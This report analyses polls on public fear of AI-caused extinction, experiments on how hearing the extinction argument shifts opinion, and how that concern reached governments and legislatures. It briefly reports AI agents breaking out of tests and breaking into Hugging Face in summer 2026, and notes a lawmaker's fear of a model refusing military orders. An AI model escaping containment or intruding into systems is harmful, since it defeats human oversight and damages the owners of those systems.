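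The same poll shows that people report more concern about extinction when a pollster names a cause. Before mentioning any particular danger, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Then 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about extinction by nuclear war is worried about extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the general category it belongs to, and a named cause gives people something to imagine. All the polls of extinction-risk concern described so far named AI, so they probably recorded more worry than people would have expressed unprompted.

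When a poll offers several levels of risk, the headline figure depends on which levels are counted together. Public First offered such a scale, and 15% of Americans chose a very small risk and 7% no threat, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. An editor could therefore truthfully report that 37% of Americans see a significant risk or worse, that 63% see at least a moderate one, or that 78% see some risk. The Express Tribune used the 63% figure and rounded it up to "about two-thirds".

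Questions about slowing down AI development vary just as much. In the same month, 48% of Public First's respondents wanted to pause development because AI is "good enough", 55% told Ipsos that a slowdown would be good, and 77% told Quinnipiac that companies should either slow down or stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. Public First's alternative to a pause was the benefits of more advanced AI, which 31% preferred. Quinnipiac let people choose between slowing and stopping, so people who thought a full stop was too drastic could still choose a slowdown. Among people who gave Ipsos a definite answer, about 81% favoured a slowdown, close to Quinnipiac's figure.

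YouGov's own tests suggest that pollsters can't get whatever answer they like by choosing the right words. In its first extinction poll, earlier in April 2023, the extinction question came right after a question about the pause letter that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that this had primed people to be afraid. In the second poll, YouGov asked about extinction before the pause, added the eight other causes, and asked about concern only among people who hadn't called extinction by AI impossible. The share concerned was again 46%.

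YouGov also randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. But with about 330 people per version, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least seven or eight points. Earlier questions and supplied arguments may still affect the results, but probably less than the answer scale and the treatment of undecided people do.

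### Who answers, and who pays for the poll

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. A probability poll uses a random sample, for example of telephone numbers or home addresses, so that nearly everyone has some chance of being selected. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards, and the pollster picks a group from it that resembles the population. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC use probability samples, and YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

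Even probability polls depend on the minority who agree to take part. For a July 2026 survey, AP-NORC (2026) reports that 24.9% of the households it tried to recruit for its standing panel had joined, and that 29.7% of the panel members invited to this survey completed it, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. Pollsters correct for unequal participation by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting can make up for a shortage of young men, but the young men who respond may still be more interested in current affairs than those who don't. The published margin of error covers only chance variation from random sampling, not bias from who chooses to take part.

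Some online respondents also click through without reading. This matters most for extreme answers, because even a few per cent of random clicks can inflate a small category. The 17% who told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity may include some of these respondents, along with others who just wanted to express strong dislike of AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, adjusted its weights for whether people passed attention checks, questions that anyone reading properly will get right.

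The AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, but its care over attention checks shows that a poll with an interested sponsor can be technically sound. Sponsors influence polls mainly through their choice of questions, their timing and what they publicise. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, less than three weeks before the institute released its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

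Two 2023 polls about the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction show roughly how far results from different organisations can diverge. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, found that 59% of American adults agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute found that 70% of voters agreed with almost the same words. Sponsorship can't explain the whole 11-point difference, because one poll sampled adults and the other voters, and the answer options may also have differed.

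### How few people make AI a priority

After its poll, Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the statement to explain why. Many thought other problems were more urgent, while others didn't believe AI could cause extinction. People in the first group may still have feared AI a little, since the statement they disagreed with calls for making the risk a global priority.

Open questions are a better guide to what is already on people's minds. When a British survey asked people to name likely causes of human extinction without giving them a list, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. In YouGov's American poll of April 2023, which did supply a list, AI was only six points behind climate change. The comparison is loose because the surveys differ in country as well as method, but it is hard to believe that nationality explains why the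 gap was 49 points in one and six in the other. The 9% may well have grown with the coverage of September 2026.

The clearest evidence on priorities comes from a poll that asked the same people whether they expected AI to cause extinction and which issues mattered most to them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which is about 25 in every 27 of those who thought it likely.

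"Don't care" in Jain's title is too strong. A voter who ranks AI third, after the cost of living and healthcare, cares about it, and "likely" could again mean anything from a serious possibility to a near-certainty. People may also choose issues they think a government can do something about. But if people who said extinction was likely had meant it as they would about their own house burning down, far more would surely have made AI a top issue. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see it in their own lives, and that opinion can move quickly once it becomes real. The poll closed before AI companies disclosed the summer's break-ins, so the 6% may have risen since.

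In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, people were also much less worried about extinction than about more familiar harms. Only 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63% for deepfakes, 54% for the loss of privacy and 45% for AI replacing human jobs. This fits the news coverage, which gave far more space to such harms than to extinction.

These results give only a loose upper limit on how many people might go from concern about AI to a career in AI safety. About 2% of Jain's voters both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top of their priorities. That would amount to several million Americans, while the field employed just over a thousand people worldwide in 2025. The polls don't show how many of those worried voters had suitable skills, knew that AI safety jobs existed or would have considered taking one.

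### Which figures form a trend

Differences between these polls can't be read as changes in opinion, because the figures come from different questions or pollsters. Comparing YouGov's 46% from April 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 would suggest that fear of extinction rose by 27 points. Another comparison would suggest that Americans became calmer over a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and company leaders called for a slowdown. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% said AI was moving too fast, while AP-NORC's October figure on the pace of development was 64%.

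Measuring a trend in opinion requires the same question, answer options and way of finding respondents each time. Our World in Data says that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys measure opinion at a single moment.

The best polling series on extinction itself comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked about the end of the human race. The first poll had 20,810 respondents, and the second had 1,989 (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the late 2024 poll, which had 1,110 respondents, and YouGov (2025) reports the two from 2025.

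| Date of YouGov poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by about ten points after the spring of 2023, then returned almost exactly to its starting level. Small differences between the polls, such as sampling adults in some years and adult citizens in others, are unlikely to have caused such a large dip. Concern was lowest when, by Wilson's account, major media had mostly stopped discussing extinction, so news coverage may have driven the changes, though the timing is only suggestive. The recovery to 45% came before the incidents and warnings of summer 2026, so those did not cause it.

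Other series ask about AI in general. They are less relevant to extinction but show how the public mood changed:

- "More harm than good in your day-to-day life": the share choosing this rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and was 53% in September.
- "More harm than good" in a poll with a middle option: Gallup (2026) reports 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.
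- "More concerned than excited" about AI in daily life: Pew Research Center (2026) found 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.
- "Negative impact on society": Reuters/Ipsos found 36% in August 2026 and 39% in September, its highest figure since it began asking in March.

Gallup's figures follow the same dip and recovery as YouGov's. They are lower than Quinnipiac's mainly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did in 2026. Concern in Pew's polls jumped once, between 2022 and 2023, and has hardly changed since. ChatGPT came into wide use and the 2023 warnings appeared between those two polls, so we can't tell from them which of the two events made people more worried.

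The most recent movements are too small to interpret. Every poll has a margin of error, and when we subtract one poll from another the two margins combine:

margin of the difference = √(m₁² + m₂²)

The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of about 3 points. If August's was similar, the difference between the two months has a margin of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac's 2-point fall between March and September is also well within its combined margin of 4.8 points. Both results are compatible with no change and with a small rise, so they don't show that the polls disagree about whether hostility to AI grew. But they make it unlikely that the summer's events caused a swing in general attitudes as large as the one Quinnipiac had recorded over the previous year.

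Responses to YouGov's question, broken down by political outlook, give some sign that fear of extinction grew more than general dislike of AI, at least among part of the public.

### Politics, age, sex and country

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The gap by party had still been small at the beginning of April, when 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The split may have opened over the summer, but the April figures are by party rather than political outlook, and comparisons between small groups are unreliable. In AP-NORC's July survey, for example, the margin of error was 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, so any difference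 between them of less than about 8 points could have been chance.

The Politico poll also found a moderate gap, with 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks these figures down by level of risk. Nearly all of the difference was in the share who saw a significant risk, which was 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. In both groups, 17% thought destruction almost certain. Harris voters were also more likely to want a pause, by 58% to 44%, but more Trump voters favoured a pause than favoured carrying on (40%), even though Trump had dismissed the warnings.

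The difference between age groups has changed even more. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The larger survey that month found the same pattern. Three years later, the figures were 43% and 44%. The groups in the 2026 poll were small, at 283 and 209 people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss of a 30-point gap.

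Pew found that concern about AI in daily life was still rising among the under-30s, while most of the rise among older people had happened by 2023. Young people's worries may have shifted towards work. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 81% of Gen Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers. AI safety has recruited heavily from universities, so a generation that worries more about AI but less about extinction could help recruitment in some ways and hurt it in others. No poll has followed the same young people over time to check whether their worries have changed in this way.

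Women are more concerned than men about AI in general, but the two groups are about equally concerned about extinction. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 87% of women and 73% of men were very or somewhat concerned about AI. On YouGov's extinction question in the spring, the figures were 46% and 45%.

Politico's poll also covered five countries outside the United States, with 12,407 respondents in all. 72news.ru gives 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. It presents these as shares of people worried about uncontrolled AI development, but they are almost certainly the shares who wanted a pause, since the American figure matches the 48% who did. If so, Americans were not unusually cautious, even though most of the companies and many of the warnings came from their country. Spain was the most favourable to AI, with 39.8% wanting development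 to continue. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also grew in Britain after the September warnings.

People who know AI better tend to be more worried about it. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age may explain some of the 2023 difference, since young people were then more concerned and probably used AI more. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and some may have felt well informed because they had read several alarming articles.

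Working in the technology industry seems to make less difference. In another survey, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that an unspecified technology would end the human race. People who had ever worked in the industry, who are among the most likely to have the skills that AI safety employers want, were about as likely to be concerned as the public as a whole (43% versus 41%) and somewhat more likely not to be concerned (51% versus 45%).

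## What hearing the extinction argument does to people

After people hear or read that AI could end humanity, they rate the danger higher on average. The rise is usually modest, and researchers have mostly measured it within minutes of exposure. There is little evidence that it leads people to act.

Researchers can measure the effect of hearing the extinction argument by questioning the same people before and after they hear it, or by randomly choosing who hears it and comparing them with a control group. Random assignment gives much stronger evidence because the groups should then be alike in everything but whether they heard the argument. Polls can't show this effect because they record what people think without controlling what they have heard.

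### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He set out its argument for about 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data.

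*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports identical anonymous surveys of the audience at the start and end of the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. For one question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, using range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

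Confidence in these estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement had little room to grow, rising from 93% before the talk to 96% after it, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The talk had most effect on people who knew least about the subject:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
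|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

These groups started with similar estimates, so the people familiar with the subject weren't already too worried to raise theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answers. A simpler explanation is that people who knew the subject had already heard most of what the talk covered. The familiarity ratings are also a little doubtful because participants gave them only at the end, when those who had just learned a lot might have underestimated what they knew beforehand.

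Random error in people's answers would have produced about as many falls as rises, so 29 rises against six falls is good evidence that something about the evening raised the estimates. It might have been the argument, or it might have been the social pressure of listening to a persuasive speaker for an hour and then being asked a question to which everyone knew his answer. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. A control group that heard Soares talk about something else would have helped to separate the two explanations. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, but his interest in the result matters less here than the survey design.

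The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. The results may therefore be a fair guide to how the argument affects curious people who come to hear it, but they are weak evidence of how it affects a television viewer who comes across it by accident.

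### News items and single arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to make the public aware of such risks, ran a before-and-after study of news coverage in April 2023. It recruited 350 American adults online and gave each of them one of seven articles or videos, so 50 people saw each item. Average concern about extinction from AI rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Yudkowsky's article in Time, which called for shutting down advanced AI development, produced the largest rise in this estimate.

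The Existential Risk Observatory also asked people, before and after reading, to list three events that might cause human extinction. For four of the seven items, about half the participants named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. That may only mean they remembered what they had just read. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) reports that among people who had read nothing beforehand, the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34%, though the Observatory calls its method rough.

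The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants shown an item from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time had some trust in that outlet. For Fox News, the figure was under 60%, and its two items raised concern least. But the items differed in content as well as source. One of the Fox items was a video of the White House responding to concerns about AI, while CNN's was an interview with Stuart Russell about why AI experiments had to pause. To isolate the effect of trust, the Observatory would have had to show the same item under different logos.

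Neither of these studies shows how far people's answers would have drifted without an argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives some idea. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, showed about 500 Americans one short written argument each and asked them for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was only about 1.3 percentage points.

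One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It did worse than most of the others at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Some of them were evidently reacting to the label or being polite. Estimates also moved more in both directions when people entered them with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

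In an early round of a survey that AI Impacts calls small and scrappy, each argument had counterarguments listed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, with Soares on stage to answer them, and became more worried. People who read the argument in a newspaper next to a sceptic's reply may react more like the AI Impacts respondents.

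The argument that experts take the risk seriously did worst at raising participants' estimates, although campaigners and journalists have relied on it heavily. A reader of the post suggested a plausible reason. The argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, but participants' median was already 11%, so some of them may have learned that experts were less worried than they were.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

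The best experiments on exposure are the three in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested the distraction argument among the public between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800 participants.

Each experiment used the same design. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

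If the distraction argument is right, people who read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the difference between the two groups. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
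|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
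| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was small, equivalent to about a quarter of readers moving up one step on a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of present harms went up, although only one rise was clearly more than chance. The other rating, in the second experiment, fell by 0.42, which came very close to the usual threshold for significance. The fall didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

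The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. There is good evidence that extinction headlines don't cause a large or consistent drop in concern about present harms, but it doesn't rule out a small one. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which fits the evidence better than the paper's title does.

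Reading five headlines in one session is also very different from seeing weeks of front pages like those of September 2026. And people can rate every harm as serious without giving anything up, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a crowded calendar has to choose among them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

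The claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions depends on a longer chain of causes. In one version, discussed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the link between the talk and the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting race then made people worry about extinction. It gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms when they resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves. Survey experiments on the public can't test either claim.

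### Which messages people say would make them act

Campaigners want people to take action on AI, but messages about extinction do badly when people judge which messages would make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages at random and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

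Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and those about existential risk came last overall.

Forcing people to choose keeps them from calling everything important, but the scores are only relative. A message can come last and still persuade many people. Nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted anyone, so the word "mobilize", which Trippenbach and colleagues use throughout, refers to what people predicted they would do. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unusual message about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the mental health average.

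Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and their paper openly argues for building a public movement. They have a professional interest in finding messages that work, but probably not in finding that the extinction message fails, since they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They overstate the result in their summary, writing that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", a claim that the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats. In the full results it was worst or second-worst for most groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. That exception could matter for recruitment, because many people enter AI safety at about that age.

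The paper gives three psychological reasons why people might not respond to warnings of extinction. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminders and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, so the accelerating progress in *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them. Finally, they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and an AI takeover is hard to relate to because nobody has experienced one.

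These explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI. Fear of death seems the weakest of the three. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death at least as strongly as runaway AI does, yet messages about them did better. Messages about children also did better, even though people in focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots when they discussed that subject. Personal relevance fits the ranking better, since most people have a job or know a child. Trippenbach and colleagues also use it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could move an audience that remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War.

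Search data give a rough check on how people behave outside surveys. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to September 2025, even at their peak in May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searching takes a few seconds, so if the warnings of 2023 had moved many people to act, some sign of it should have appeared in these data.

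### From believing to acting

The Harvard survey and the message test measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though the extinction argument moved one audience and not the other. Kestin and Soares asked whether people's estimates of the risk rose after an hour on the subject, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked which of several sentences would make people act. The argument can raise people's estimates without giving them anything to do about the risk. Someone can come to believe that the risk is 60% instead of 40% and still be more willing to sign a petition about her son's job prospects than one about extinction.

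Interviews with AI researchers come closest to tracking whether people who hear the argument later act on it. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, an interviewer spent 40 to 60 minutes with each of 97 researchers, presenting arguments about risks from advanced AI and discussing the researchers' objections. The interviewer contacted 86 of them five to six months later, and 82 replied, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Of those asked, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it caused them to take some new action in their work.

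These are large effects for one conversation, if the answers are accurate. But the researchers were reporting to the person who had interviewed them, there was no comparison group, and a "new action" could be as small as reading a paper. None of the people who took new action had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. With so few people this may be chance, but it is a reason to be careful about using stated interest to predict behaviour. When the interviewer asked what would get them to work on alignment, researchers wanted to know about concrete projects close to their existing work. A more frightening argument wouldn't help with that part of the problem, because they still wouldn't see a job they could do.

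None of these studies tested whether hearing the extinction argument changes anyone's career plans. The interviewer asked about interest in alignment work but had no earlier answers to compare with. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition on responsible AI development, but the main text of their article doesn't report the result, and signing a petition takes much less commitment than applying for a job.

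Ordinary survey experiments are poorly suited to testing whether the extinction argument leads people into AI safety work, because that outcome is so rare. Suppose extinction headlines led one reader in 10,000 to apply for a job in AI safety. If Hoes and Gilardi's participants were split evenly between the four groups, about 2,700 people read those headlines. The expected number of new applicants among them would be 0.27, so the experiment would almost certainly detect no effect. But the same rate across an audience of ten million would produce 1,000 applicants, about as many as worked in the field in 2025. A message could therefore be an effective way to recruit even if it had no effect on the average person.

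A better test would start with people who might plausibly apply, such as computer science students. If 1% of them would apply to a safety course or job anyway, and the argument doubled that to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is large but feasible. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen, 2026) describes a similar registered experiment, which randomly gives people different information about AI and measures which of two fields they prefer and where they intend to apply. The researchers may also link the answers to official records of applications and enrolment. The experiment is about how AI affects career prospects, but the same method could be used to compare students who had heard the case for extinction risk with students who had not.

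## How concern reached government and the jobs it created there

Persuading a prime minister that AI could end humanity can lead to an institute with a hundred jobs, whereas persuading an ordinary voter rarely leads to anything. Warnings reached officials through briefings from scientists and company heads, government summits, campaigners who asked for meetings, specialists who joined their staff, and complaints from voters. In 2023 experts and company heads had the most influence. By the American elections of November 2026 voters had much more influence than before, though many of them were angrier about data centres than about extinction.

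### Bletchley and the first institutes

In April 2023, before the best-known warnings about AI appeared, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, mainly so that Britain could build and use them. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the extinction statement came out within a week. In June he put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just written in the Financial Times that the world should slow the race to "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities.

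On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the US government announced an institute of its own. The sequence of events suggests that a few scientists, investors and company heads influenced these decisions more than voters did, though the headlines that spring probably made it easier for Sunak to act.

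Congress heard from many of the same people. Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell followed in July. The subcommittee's senior members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, became two of the senators most concerned about advanced AI. The witnesses may have persuaded them, or the senators may have called the hearings because they were already worried.

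Political interest in AI safety then declined. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That month the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models, with more emphasis on national security. This suggests that a government can keep the specialists it has hired even after its leaders lose interest in the original reason for hiring them.

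### ControlAI's campaign in Westminster

ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London, tries to persuade legislators by meeting them. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) writes that the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026 and won the support of more than 110 in Britain. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. Miotti also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

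The British signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, as leading the effort.

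The campaign reported these figures itself, and they count meetings and signatures rather than how many legislators changed their minds. Legislators who agree to a meeting about superintelligence may already be worried about it. Still, 110 supporters is somewhat under a tenth of the members of both houses, which is a lot for a subject few politicians discussed in 2022.

Far fewer have backed specific legislation. ControlAI advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and just over ten MPs supported it. This is partly because many of the campaign's supporters sit in the Lords and can't sign an MPs' amendment. It is also much easier for a politician to agree that superintelligence is a threat than to vote for a power to switch off data centres. ControlAI has written a full draft bill and presented it to the prime minister's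 office, but it has not yet secured the binding regulation it wants.

### Congress before the elections

In April 2026 members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news account reposted by Rep. Min's office, the discussion "took a turn toward the existential", though members' specific worries were more varied. One feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and another asked about sexual images of real people. A third worried that a model might stop American forces from killing someone because it judged the act immoral, which is almost the opposite of the usual fear about military AI.

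After the summer's break-ins, members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). The break-ins would have given officials reason to do this even if polls had shown little public concern about AI.

In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

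On 15 September Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at a Washington conference run by the Future of Life Institute. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that they were never on stage together and wanted opposite policies on China. Sanders called for a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital. According to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, Bannon also wanted Trump to act by executive order, without waiting for Congress. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* wrote that the two men had "joined forces", which overstates how much they had in common. Two Republican members of Congress, Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, also spoke. The event is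 good evidence that alarm about AI had spread across the parties, but it produced no joint programme.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, published their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 3 September, but Sanders was still promising the bill on the 15th.) The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the press release, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban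 artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and describes it as unlikely to pass.

The ban's effect would depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The press release describes AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured computer systems. If any one of these were enough, the ban might already cover some existing products, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

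### After the midterms

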